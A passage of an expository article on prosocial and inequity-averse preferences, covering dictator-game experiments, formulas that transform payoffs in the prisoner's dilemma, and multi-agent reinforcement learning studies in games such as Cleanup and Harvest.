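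In a second experiment, 9 of 21 people left under these conditions, but only 1 of 24 did so when the recipient would never find out about the game whether or not they left. People apparently paid to keep the recipient from knowing they could have given more. They might have partly wanted to spare the recipient's feelings, but they plainly weren't paying so that the recipient would have more money.

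Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, hid the consequences instead. In the ordinary version, the dictator could take \$6 and leave the other person \$1, or take \$5 and leave them \$5, and 74% chose the even split. In the other version, the dictator still got \$6 or \$5, but a coin toss had decided which option was better for the recipient. The dictator could find out at no cost by clicking a button. Of 32 dictators, 14 did not click. When the \$6 option did hurt the recipient, only 6 of 16 dictators chose the even split. It seems that many people will be fair if they have to see the consequences, but would prefer not to see them.

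The samples are small, and neither experiment measured SVO, so the experiments can't show whether people with high scores would leave or look away less often than others. But an SVO test closely resembles the ordinary dictator game, in which nobody can leave and both amounts are visible. Pletzer and colleagues add that participants in these tests learn that the other person is making the same choices about them. Participants therefore have reason to think about what the other person would consider fair, and perhaps about what they themselves will get in return.

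### Concern or relief

Even a person who responds to someone else's suffering may be trying to end her own discomfort at the sight of it. The psychologist Daniel Batson spent much of his career trying to separate this motive from concern for the other person. He made it easy for people in his experiments to leave. Someone who wants relief can get it by helping or by walking away, and will tend to walk away if that is easier. But walking away doesn't satisfy a person who wants the sufferer to be better off, because the suffering continues.

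In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?*, Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981) had 44 students watch a young woman called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks. (She was acting, on videotape.) They told some students that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, which was meant to increase empathy, and told others that she was very different. Some students could leave after the first two of ten rounds of shocks, while others would have to watch all ten. The researchers then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. The table shows how many agreed:

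| | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

Students who thought Elaine was different helped mostly when they would otherwise have had to keep watching, as people who want relief would. Those who thought she was similar helped whether or not they could leave. With 11 students in each condition, the percentages are rough, but the gap between 18% and 91% is large.

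A student who can leave the room might still have a selfish reason to help, such as expecting to feel guilty afterwards. In later experiments, Batson gave people a good excuse not to help, and those who felt empathy still tended to help. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued instead that people help because empathy makes them sad and helping cheers them up. They later argued that people help those they feel close to because they see part of themselves in them. This second idea is especially hard to rule out here, because Batson's team had increased empathy by making Elaine seem similar to the students. If Cialdini is right, the students were partly helping themselves, although Elaine would have benefited just as much.

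Unlike Batson's experiments, an SVO test doesn't offer people an easy way to leave. A high score is good evidence that a person will give something up when she is faced with the choice and can see what the other person would lose. It is weaker evidence that she wants the other person to do well. Some people very probably do, since neither confusion nor a wish for relief explains all the helping in these experiments, but the score doesn't show which people do. To find out, a researcher would have to change the situation so that concern for the other person leads to a different choice than other motives would, for example by letting people opt out quietly or by making the gift useless to the recipient. The same limits apply to an AI agent's high score.

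## How does caring about another's payoff change the game?

A player who cares what the other player gets acts on different payoffs from those in the game's table. In a 1978 theory, the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut distinguished given payoffs, which come from the situation and each person's own needs and skills, from effective payoffs, which are the ones a person acts on. *Interpersonal transformations in married and cohabiting couples* (Borden, 1983) gives the example of an imaginary couple whose apartment needs cleaning. The man would most like his partner to clean it alone, which he rates at +8, while he rates cleaning it together at only +3. After he considers her feelings and remembers that he enjoys doing things with her, cleaning together rises to +8 and becomes his favourite outcome.

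Kelley and Thibaut listed four aims that could lead people to depart from their given payoffs: the best outcome for the other person, the largest joint outcome, and the smallest or largest difference between the two people's outcomes. But people may also depart from them for selfish reasons. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) include strategy and long-term goals among the causes.

Nobody can observe a person's effective payoffs directly, and Borden asks whether the distinction between given and effective payoffs describes a real mental process or is only a useful way to think about one. Kelley thought the process was real. A reinforcement learner's effective payoffs are known, because the designer writes the formula that computes them from the given payoffs, and the agent trains on the result.

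Five such formulas follow, all applied to the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player in this game has two reasons to defect, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues call greed and fear in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Greed is the wish to get 5 rather than 3 when the other player cooperates, and fear is the wish to get 1 rather than 0 when the other player defects.

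If a formula removes only the fear, the game becomes Chicken, where the best reply is to do the opposite of what the other player does. If it removes only the greed, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, where the best reply is to do the same as the other player. If it removes both, cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

### A weight on the other's payoff

The simplest formula adds the other player's payoff, multiplied by a weight w:

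effective payoff = own + w × other

*Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) traces this idea to the 1880s. For the row player, it gives:

| Outcome | Own, other | Effective payoff | If w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 + 3w | 4.5 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0, 5 | 5w | 2.5 |
| Only Row defects | 5, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 + w | 1.5 |

Against a cooperator, Row does better by cooperating if 3 + 3w is more than 5, so w must exceed 2/3. Against a defector, 5w must be more than 1 + w, so w must exceed 1/4. Each threshold is the payoff Row gives up by cooperating divided by the payoff Column gains.

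For weights between 1/4 and 2/3, the game is Chicken. A player with a weight of 0.5 cooperates with a defector (2.5 rather than 1.5) but defects on a cooperator (5 rather than 4.5). This fairly caring player takes advantage only of cooperators because the formula counts only points, and in this game helping a defector means giving up fewer of its own points than helping a cooperator. If the player doesn't know what the other will do, it should cooperate only when it puts the chance of cooperation below 2/3. Pruitt and Kimmel's goal-expectation hypothesis predicts the opposite for prosocial people, that they cooperate when they expect cooperation.

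The weight a designer needs depends on the game, and Chicken appears here because of the particular payoffs. In the public goods game with \$20 each, every dollar contributed costs the contributor 50 cents and gives the other three players \$1.50 between them, however much the others contribute. A weight above 1/3 on each of their payoffs is therefore always enough to make contributing the better choice, and no range of weights turns the game into Chicken.

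### The same weight as an angle

Griesinger and Livingston's geometry leads to a second way of writing the formula:

effective payoff = cos θ × own + sin θ × other

Dividing cos θ × own + sin θ × other by cos θ gives own + tan θ × other, and doesn't change which option is best. The weight on the other player's payoff is therefore tan θ. A weight of 1/4 corresponds to an angle of 14.0 degrees, and a weight of 2/3 to 33.7 degrees. At 45 degrees the weight is 1, and cooperation is best whatever the other player does.

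The angle can also describe players whom an ordinary weight describes badly. A pure altruist, at 90 degrees, would need an infinite weight. For a competitor, at −45 degrees, the effective payoffs (ignoring a common factor of 0.71) are 0 when both players make the same choice, 5 for defecting alone and −5 for cooperating alone. Defecting is now better by 5 points whatever the other player does, whereas in the original game it is better by 2 points if the other player cooperates and by 1 if they defect.

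A slider score can't be used in place of θ here. A score of 37.09 fits any θ from 0.43 to 1, so we can't tell from it whether a person's θ is above 2/3, which determines whether she would cooperate with a cooperator.

### A dislike of unequal outcomes

Someone who wanted only to minimise the difference between the players would copy the other player's move, and wouldn't mind whether both got 3 or both got 1. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, combined this dislike of inequality with an ordinary interest in one's own payoff. For two players, their formula is:

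effective payoff = own − envy × (other's lead) − guilt × (own lead)

A player can't be both behind and ahead of the other player, so at most one of the two penalties applies. Researchers commonly call the setting for disadvantageous inequality (being behind) envy and the setting for advantageous inequality (being ahead) guilt.

The equal outcomes keep their values of 3 and 1. Defecting on a cooperator gives 5 − 5 × guilt, which is less than 3 when guilt is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector gives 0 − 5 × envy, which is always less than 1, so no setting makes it the best choice. Guilt above 0.4 therefore turns the game into a Stag Hunt. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives the guilt threshold for any prisoner's dilemma as the amount a player gains by defecting on a cooperator (here 2) divided by the gap between the two players' payoffs when only one defects (here 5).

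Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than envy. Someone with a guilt of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar, which they find very implausible. At 0.5, a person who is ahead doesn't care whether they keep a dollar or give it to the other player. Less guilt is enough for a player to cooperate with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, because they give up 2 points and the other player gains 3. An agent with a guilt of 0.45 would therefore cooperate with a cooperator but keep everything in a dictator game, so a designer who tested it only as a dictator would call it selfish.

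Envy doesn't affect the guilt threshold of 0.4, but it makes cooperating riskier. If guilt and envy are both 0.5, a player should cooperate only if it is at least 87.5% sure that the other will. Raising envy to 1 increases that to about 92%. Two players who strongly dislike inequality can therefore easily both defect, since neither wants to end up with less than the other.

### A target for the split

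McKee and colleagues, who trained the apple-picking agents, used an angle in a different way. Their formula starts from the angle of the rewards that the agent and the others actually received:

actual angle = arctan (other / own)

effective payoff = own − w × |target angle − actual angle|

In larger groups, "other" is the average reward of everyone else. An agent with a target angle of 45 degrees wants equal rewards. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma both match this target, so their payoffs stay at 3 and 1. If one player gets 5 and the other gets 0, the first player's angle is 0 degrees and the second's is 90, each 45 degrees (0.785 radians) from the target.

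Defecting on a cooperator is thus worth 5 − 0.785w, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation when w is above about 2.55 per radian. Cooperating with a defector is worth −0.785w, which is always less than the 1 from mutual defection. Above that threshold, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, as it does with enough guilt. An agent set to 45 degrees will defect against a defector under this formula but cooperate under the cosine formula.

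The target angle makes a large difference. At 90 degrees, the agent wants all the reward to go to the other player. The game is then Chicken for weights between about 1.27 and 2.55, and above 2.55 cooperating is best whatever the other player does. At 0 degrees, which McKee and colleagues call individualistic, the agent prefers 3 points for itself and none for the other player to 3 points each. An individualist in the cosine formula would be indifferent between these outcomes, because its own reward is the same in both.

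The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, not their size, as McKee and colleagues note. The penalty is therefore the same for a player who gets 100 while the other gets nothing as for one who gets 0.01. Awkwardly, multiplying every payoff by the same number can also change what an agent does. If the payoffs are ten times as large (50, 30, 10 and 0), defecting on a cooperator gains 20 points instead of 2, but the penalty is unchanged, so the weight has to exceed about 25.5 for the agent to cooperate. An agent with a weight of 3 would cooperate with a cooperator in the original game but defect in the larger one. With the other four formulas, multiplying all payoffs by ten doesn't change the thresholds.

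Adding the same amount to every payoff causes a similar problem. If every payoff rises by 2 points, a lone defector gets 7 and the other player gets 2. This split is only about 29 degrees from the target, so the weight has to exceed about 3.94. The temptation to defect is still 2 points, and the other formulas give the same thresholds as before. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, added 2 to every reward in a coin-collecting game in two of their three studies, so nobody could lose points. An agent trained on the new rewards with the old weight would have had a different incentive to cooperate.

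The earlier McKee study used weights of 0.2 and 0.1 in its two games. Those numbers can't be compared directly with 2.55, because the agents' penalties applied at every step of a long game and depended on rewards averaged over time.

### What if everyone did the same?

A player can also have a reason to cooperate without giving any weight to the other's payoff. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe someone who partly asks what would happen if both players acted as they do:

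effective payoff = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other made the same move

The setting κ (kappa) is the degree of morality. At 0 the player is purely selfish, and at 1 it follows a version of Kant's rule of acting only as one would want everyone to act.

Cooperating with a cooperator gives 3(1 − κ) + 3κ, or 3. Defecting on a cooperator gives 5(1 − κ) + κ, or 5 − 4κ, because two defectors would get 1 each. Cooperation is therefore better if κ is above 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating gives 3κ and defecting gives 1, so cooperation is better if κ is above 1/3. If κ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the game is Chicken again.

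The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 apply to players who must choose a single move. Alger and Weibull allow players to randomise, so their thresholds for an equivalent game are 1/4 and 2/3. Two players with a κ of 0.5 would then each cooperate with a probability of 2/3. A player with a κ of 0.3 would never cooperate with a defector if forced to choose a single move, but would occasionally do so if allowed to randomise.

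When players can randomise, the thresholds are the same as for a weight on the other's payoff, but the motives are different. Alger and Weibull show this with an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two players get nothing if they choose the same action. If they choose differently, the one who picks the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone picks the first action. An altruistic visitor would pick the second action to give the local person 2, and a selfish visitor would pick it to get 1 instead of nothing. A visitor with a κ of 1 would follow the rule that would be best if both players followed it, which is to toss a coin. The local person then gets 1 on average, compared with 2 from meeting the selfish visitor.

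### What the thresholds mean for defectors

The table brings together the thresholds for players who choose one move outright.

| Formula | Best to cooperate with a cooperator | Best to cooperate with a defector | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the other's payoff | w above 2/3 | w above 1/4 | Chicken between them |
| Cosine and sine | above 33.7° | above 14.0° | Chicken between them |
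| Inequity aversion | guilt above 0.4 | never | Stag Hunt above 0.4 |
| Target angle of 45° | w above 2.55 per radian | never | Stag Hunt above 2.55 |
| Homo moralis | κ above 1/2 | κ above 1/3 | Chicken between them |

Settings from different papers are not interchangeable, even when they share a name. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses another formula, with an "altruism level" whose threshold in the prisoner's dilemma is a ratio of logarithms.

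A designer might reasonably call any of these four agents prosocial: one with a weight of 1 on the other's payoff, one with a guilt of 0.5, one with a 45-degree target and a penalty weight of 3, and one with a κ of 0.6. Paired with a cooperator, they all cooperate and get 3. Paired with a defector, the first and last agents still cooperate, so they get 0 and the defector gets 5. The other two defect and get 1. A tester who used only cooperative partners would see no difference between the four. The agents that cooperate with everyone are easy to exploit, while a pair of agents that defect against defectors can get stuck in mutual defection if each expects the other to defect.

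People resemble the second pair more closely. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026), which also trained a language model on the homo moralis formula, reports data that Van Leeuwen and Alger collected from 112 people. They played six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other saw that move before responding. On average, 31% said they would cooperate after the first player cooperated, and 6% after the first player defected.

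A simple weight on the other's payoff can't explain this. In four of the six games, cooperating with a defector required a smaller weight than cooperating with a cooperator. If people differed only in their weights, more of them should have cooperated with defectors than with cooperators in those four games, but fewer did in all six. Inequity aversion fits the pattern better. So does the idea that people care less about someone who has just defected on them, but none of the five formulas includes this. *Revealed Preferences in a Sequential Prisoners' Dilemma* (2017) compared six models of social and moral preferences in a game of this kind and also found clear differences in how well they explained people's choices.

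Van Leeuwen and Alger fitted a formula that combines inequity aversion with homo moralis to people's choices in these and other games. They estimated envy at 0.16, guilt at 0.24 and κ at 0.10. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these values would reduce the gain from defecting on a cooperator from 2 points to 0.4, and increase the gain from defecting on a defector from 1 point to 1.5. A player with these preferences would still defect in both cases. But the estimates describe an average over people who may differ a great deal, and someone with slightly more guilt would prefer to cooperate with a cooperator, which would make the game a Stag Hunt.

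## What happens when learning agents are made averse to inequality?

The guilt threshold of 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma applies to players who know the payoffs and choose once. A reinforcement learner must learn which actions earn reward over thousands of small actions, while the other agents are learning too. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind extended Fehr and Schmidt's formula from one-shot games to such learners, and many later studies use their two games, Cleanup and Harvest.

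### Cleanup and Harvest

In both games, five agents play on a grid for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 squares, earns 1 point for every apple it collects, and can fire a beam that fines another agent. If the beam hits, the shooter loses 1 point and the target loses 50, but there is no penalty for a miss.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if a river elsewhere on the map is clean enough. Waste builds up until it covers 40% of the river, and the apples grow more slowly as the waste spreads. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, so somebody has to clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning brings no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the apples, which makes this a public goods game.

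Harvest works much like the orchard of McKee and colleagues. An empty square with three or more apples within two squares has a 5% chance of growing a new apple at each step, so regrowth takes 20 steps on average. With two apples nearby it takes 50 steps, with one it takes 200, and with none the apple never grows back.

Hughes and colleagues checked that the two games were social dilemmas by altering them so that some agents had to cooperate and others had to defect, then comparing their scores. Defectors did better than cooperators in the same group, but everyone did better when all cooperated. Ordinary selfish learners did poorly in both games.

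### Rewards that arrive at different times

Fehr and Schmidt's penalties for being behind (envy) and ahead (guilt) are based on final payoffs, but in these games rewards arrive over many steps. Two agents rarely collect apples on the same step, so comparing rewards at each step puts whichever agent has just eaten ahead of the others, even if it had eaten nothing for the previous 500 steps. The guilt penalty then reduces the reward for almost every apple by the same amount, regardless of how many the agent has eaten overall.

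Hughes and colleagues therefore compare traces. A trace is a running total of one agent's rewards that shrinks at every step, so that recent rewards count most:

trace = decay × previous trace + new reward

Suppose the decay is 0.9. An agent that eats an apple every five steps has a trace between about 1.6 and 2.4. Another agent has been cleaning and has a trace of 0. When it finally eats an apple, its trace rises to 1, which is still behind, so it pays no guilt penalty. At each step, the agent's training reward is:

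effective reward = own reward − envy × (others' average lead) − guilt × (own average lead)

The leads are differences between traces, and an agent that is not ahead counts as having a lead of zero.

The best results came with envy at 5 and guilt at 0.05. These settings can't be compared with those for one-shot games, such as the threshold of 0.4 in the prisoner's dilemma, or with estimates for people, because an agent is penalized for a lead at every step until the lead fades. With a decay of 0.9, an apple that puts an agent ahead of everyone reduces its reward by 0.05 at first, then by 0.045, and so on, for a total of 0.5, or half the apple's value. In the paper's main text, α stands for envy and β for guilt, but in the theoretical part of the appendix the meanings are reversed.

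Each agent also observes everyone's traces at every step, so the traces are an input to the finished policy as well as part of the training reward. The policy may therefore not work where agents can't see how well the others are doing.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

When all five agents in Cleanup had guilt, the group found solutions in which two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and collected far more apples than selfish learners did. Envy didn't help, because an envious agent can fine a free-rider but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt makes cleaning more attractive because cleaning produces apples for the agents that are behind, which reduces the guilty agent's penalty.

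Guilt had to be widespread in the group to work. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since selfish agents can eat while the guilty ones clean. A simplified calculation in their appendix helps explain why. A defector is ahead of every cooperator but not of other defectors, so its guilt penalty grows with the share of cooperators in the group. Considering only short-term rewards, cooperation is better if the guilt setting multiplied by that share is more than 1. Even if everyone else cooperated, guilt would have to exceed 1, a level Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people. With traces, a setting of 0.05 could add up to more than 1 only if the decay were above 0.95. The calculation is only a rough guide because it leaves out the apples that cleaning eventually produces.

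In Harvest, guilt in all five agents helped slightly. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined the others, and they learned to harvest more slowly.

The arithmetic shows why it would. Suppose the decay is again 0.9 and an envious agent has eaten nothing lately. A neighbour that eats an apple every five steps has an average trace of 2, so the envious agent loses 2.5 points per step (5 × 2, divided by the four other agents). A hit lowers the neighbour's trace by 50 and keeps it below zero for about 30 steps. By firing once, the envious agent therefore loses 1 point but avoids losing about 75 to envy, while the group loses 51 points in fines.

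This incentive depends only on who is ahead, not on whether they have overharvested. Hughes and colleagues suggest it still works because avoiding the policing agent may itself be cooperative in Harvest, presumably by drawing agents away from crowded patches. They call the result "grossly inefficient" because the fines consume much of the group's gains.

Totals in Harvest can also be misleadingly high when one agent never learns to collect apples, because the remaining four then find it easier to harvest sustainably. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) excludes such runs and notes that Hughes and colleagues did the same.

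### A preference or an early warning?

Hughes and colleagues think the penalties work largely by giving the learner an earlier signal of long-term harm. A selfish agent that strips a patch gets its apples immediately but loses reward only hundreds of actions later, and trial-and-error learning is poor at linking that loss to its cause. A penalty for being ahead or a fine from an envious neighbour arrives while the agent is still overeating.

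They tested this by delaying the added reward, which should have mattered little if the penalties worked only by making cooperation more worthwhile overall. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup, and in Harvest agents policed effectively only when the envy signal coincided with the overharvesting. The timing is evidently necessary, but the test doesn't show that it is sufficient, because a delay makes any reward harder to learn from, including one that really changes what is worth doing.

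*Inequity aversion reduces travel time in the traffic light control problem* (2023) also suggests that the term can help without acting as a dislike of inequality. The study added it to agents that controlled traffic signals, using data from Hangzhou and Jinan in China. The best setting was 0.4 with guilt alone and −0.2 with envy alone. The negative value means that agents received a bonus for doing worse than others, which is hard to describe as envy but may still have been a useful training signal.

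### Giving at a loss

Hughes and colleagues also built three small versions of the dictator game, in which two agents in separate rooms can affect each other only by pressing a button. In Dictate, the left agent has all the apples and can send whatever it hasn't eaten to the other room. In Give, the left agent has twice as many apples as the right agent and can add apples to the other room without giving up any of its own. In Take, the right agent has fewer apples and can destroy the left agent's remaining ones without getting any of them.

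Selfish agents had no reason to press the button in any of these games, and they behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in Give and Dictate, where they could only lose apples by doing so. Envious agents pressed it in Take. The same setting that protected the orchard in Harvest led here to destruction that benefited no one.

The guilty agents lost apples by giving them away, but doing so could increase their training reward, which included a penalty for being ahead. The results show that this penalty can outweigh the reward from an agent's own apples but, as with the spared apples in the orchard, we can't infer the agent's motive from them.

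### Later tests

Traces record only past rewards, so an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it, and an agent that has just eaten looks rich. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retested the original design with a newer learning algorithm. In Cleanup with five agents, inequity-averse learners collected 964 apples per episode, compared with 248 for selfish ones. But strong guilt made the agents stop eating altogether, so only weak guilt was usable.

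Mohamed and colleagues then had each agent learn to predict its own reward and apply that prediction to what the others saw and did, so it no longer needed to know their rewards. They also added to the comparison an estimate of the reward each agent would soon receive. The total rose to 1,353 apples, and the poorest agent's share rose from 96 to 251. Each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that crediting cleaners with their future apples caused the improvement, though they did not isolate the cause. These agents could see the whole map. When the researchers limited them to a window of 15 by 15 squares, as in the original experiments, they collected nothing.

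Results in Harvest were much worse. With seven agents and the original design, the average total was −1,935 points, compared with 211 for selfish learners. The eight runs varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to a typical run, but only fines can produce a total that low, so agents in some groups clearly fined each other repeatedly. A single envious agent in a group of five may police the others, but when all seven agents are envious, each has a reason to fine whoever is ahead.

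*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) also reported weaker results with only two agents. In a harder version of Cleanup, where half of all cleaning attempts failed, inequity aversion raised an equality score from 0.34 to 0.60 but left the amount of cleaning about the same. Both agents cleaned regularly in only two of ten runs. The free-rider mostly left more apples for the cleaner instead of helping to clean. In Harvest, two inequity-averse agents collected slightly less than two selfish agents and depleted the apples. Wei and colleagues describe their agents as comparing rewards from the previous time step, so these results may not be a fair test of traces.

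Other researchers have changed what the agents compare. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that rewards don't reflect each agent's contribution to the conditions everyone benefits from. Its method estimates what the environment would have looked like without a given agent, and it produced higher group rewards than inequity aversion. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), agents playing Cleanup mainly dislike having a worse reputation than their peers and, to a lesser extent, dislike contributing much more than their peers do. An agent that cleans therefore no longer counts as disadvantaged merely because it hasn't eaten yet.

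### When agents have different opportunities

A more basic objection is that equal rewards are the wrong target when agents have different opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The table shows their sentences as negative payoffs, with the first-time offender's first:

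| | Repeat offender cooperates | Repeat offender defects |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offender cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First-time offender defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each prisoner shortens their own sentence by one year by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they also dislike inequality. The repeat offender is always behind and narrows the gap by three years by defecting, from 5 to 2 or from 8 to 5, so envy adds a reason to defect. The first-time offender is always ahead and narrows the gap by cooperating, so a guilt setting above 1/3 is enough to make cooperation the better choice. One prisoner then cooperates and the other exploits them, although the preference was meant to produce mutual cooperation.

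Demir and colleagues correct this by measuring each agent against its own range:

normalised trace = (trace − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

Applying the same calculation to the prisoners' payoffs gives each of them 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other prisoner gets 0. Mutual cooperation now counts as an equal outcome, and guilt discourages each prisoner from defecting when the other cooperates.

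The modified method also multiplies each agent's envy and guilt by a number specific to that agent, which is meant to be higher for agents with more influence on the environment. Agents no longer see everyone's traces. Each one learns the traces of agents within view, which also pass on their latest estimates of the other agents' traces.

Demir and colleagues tested all the corrections together in two games. In one of them, Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours, and an agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. The richer agent earned 1.5 points for each coin it took and lost 3 when the other agent took one of its coins. The poorer agent earned 0.5 and lost 1. Selfish agents took coins of both colours and averaged about zero, which is what these payoffs predict if half the coins each agent takes belong to the other. Ordinary inequity aversion produced some cooperation,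 though less from the richer agent. With the corrections, both agents learned to collect only their own coins, and learned faster.

The second game was a version of Harvest with ten agents, where the beam removes its target for 25 steps instead of fining it. Five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and the other five earned 0.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the poorer agents received such large envy penalties that they stopped moving, and the richer ones took the remaining apples. Under the target-angle formula of McKee and colleagues, set to 45 degrees, the poorer agents apparently aimed their beams at the richer ones, since this reduced the gap. With the corrections, both types harvested and were out of the game equally often.

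These experiments support the objection better than they support any particular remedy, because Demir and colleagues compared the originals only with all three changes combined. The multipliers are also hard to derive from the principle behind them. In Harvest, the richer agents got 6 and the poorer ones 4, as one would expect. But in another version of Coins, where one agent could take the other's coin to make only its own colour appear for 25 steps, that agent got only 8, while the ordinary agent got 13.5.

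Normalising has its own drawbacks. The range comes from the agent's own history, so an agent that has always done badly has a low maximum, and even a small success will make it look well off. The formula also treats any permanent advantage as fair, so the repeat offender's five extra years no longer count as inequality. That may be right for a deserved sentence, but a designer who wanted the richer agents in Harvest to leave more apples for the poorer ones would need a different target.

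## What happens when learning agents are rewarded for others' gains?

Inequity aversion gives an agent a reason to narrow gaps in reward, and destroying a rival's apples narrows them just as effectively as sharing. Reward mixing avoids this problem by adding a share of the other agents' rewards to an agent's own, so the agent gains when others gain. But when every agent's reward comes mostly from the others' rewards, a few agents can end up taking nearly everything.

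### Finding the better equilibrium

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied games in which cooperation brings higher rewards but is risky. In the simplest one, two players each choose to hunt a stag or to forage. They get 2 each if both hunt, and a forager gets 1 whatever the other does. The stag gores anyone who hunts alone, and the researchers varied the penalty for this. If a lone hunter gets −2, neither player gains by switching alone when both hunt or when both forage. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, but both players get more when they hunt together.

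Reward mixing changes the payoffs as follows:

effective payoff = (1 − α) × own + α × partner's

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, and one with α = 0.5 weighs its own payoff and the other agent's equally. The table shows what each gains or loses by hunting instead of foraging.

| | If the partner hunts | If the partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent (α = 0) | gains 1 | loses 3 |
| Prosocial agent (α = 0.5) | gains 2.5 | loses 1.5 |

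A selfish agent should therefore hunt only if it estimates a more than 75% chance that its partner will hunt. The prosocial agent's threshold is 37.5%, because its own injury counts half as much and because foraging would leave a hunting partner alone with the stag.

The threshold matters because the agents learn from each other. If both start above their thresholds, each sees the other hunt and becomes more confident. If both start below, they forage and become more doubtful. If each agent's starting estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, two selfish agents both start above their thresholds 6% of the time and both below 56% of the time. These figures are 16% and 28% with one prosocial agent, and 39% and 14% with two. In the remaining cases, the outcome depends on which agent changes its behaviour first.

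When Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on this game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. A designer who wants only a high score for their own agent may therefore do better by rewarding it for its partner's gains as well. The researchers recommend keeping α at or below 0.5, so that the agent gives up some of its own payoff only when this increases the combined payoff.

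The benefit depends heavily on the game. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making only the central one prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five were connected to each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In another game, five players each chose how much effort to put into a project, and the lowest effort determined how well it did. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial, probably because extra effort by one player helps nobody until the others also make more.

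How easily agents discover cooperation by chance also matters. In a version of the Stag Hunt on a small grid, the stag chased the nearest agent. An untrained agent was likely to meet the stag alone and learn to avoid it, so a single prosocial agent made little difference. A single prosocial agent helped more in a game where picking a young plant gave the picker 1 point but picking a mature one gave each player 2. Once one agent waited for plants to mature, the other easily learned to wait.

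Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that the agent would do better to be selfish if its partner can't learn. Rewarding an agent for others' gains also adds noise to its training signal when it has little influence over those gains.

### Uniform and mixed populations

In their 2020 study, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on their orchard game. They drew five agents for each episode and ran 100 such groups in parallel. Every agent had a target angle and received a penalty for missing it.

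In a uniform population, all 30 agents had the same target of 0 degrees (everything for itself), 45 (equal shares) or 90 (everything for the others). In a mixed population, the targets varied around an average between 15 and 75 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 6 to 11 degrees. The researchers trained 12 uniform and 80 mixed populations on each game. In the table, an equality score of 0 means one agent got everything, and 1 means all agents got the same amount.

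| Population | Cleanup: total return | Cleanup: equality | Orchard: total return | Orchard: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | −9.9 | 0.16 | 587.6 | 0.90 |
| All at 45° | 1.1 | 0.54 | 665.9 | 0.97 |
| All at 90° | 563.8 | 0.41 | 1,552.7 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 6.3 | 0.38 | 764.1 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 318.5 | 0.64 | 860.9 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,938.5 | 0.87 | 1,167.9 | 0.76 |

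The mixed populations with an average of 75 degrees did best in Cleanup, earning more than three times the altruists' total and splitting it much more equally. Their total comes to about 65 points per agent per episode if the totals cover all 30 agents, as the median returns suggest. In the orchard, the uniform altruists had the highest total but split it very unequally.

McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return, because a few agents with high returns can raise the total without raising the median. In Cleanup, the median return averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones. In the orchard, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones.

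McKee and colleagues credit the variety of settings for these results, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. They trained no uniform population at 60 or 75 degrees, so the best mixed populations differ from the uniform altruists in average target as well as variety. They tested both mixed and uniform populations only at an average of 45 degrees, where the mixed populations did slightly better in both games. These differences were small compared with the variation between mixed populations.

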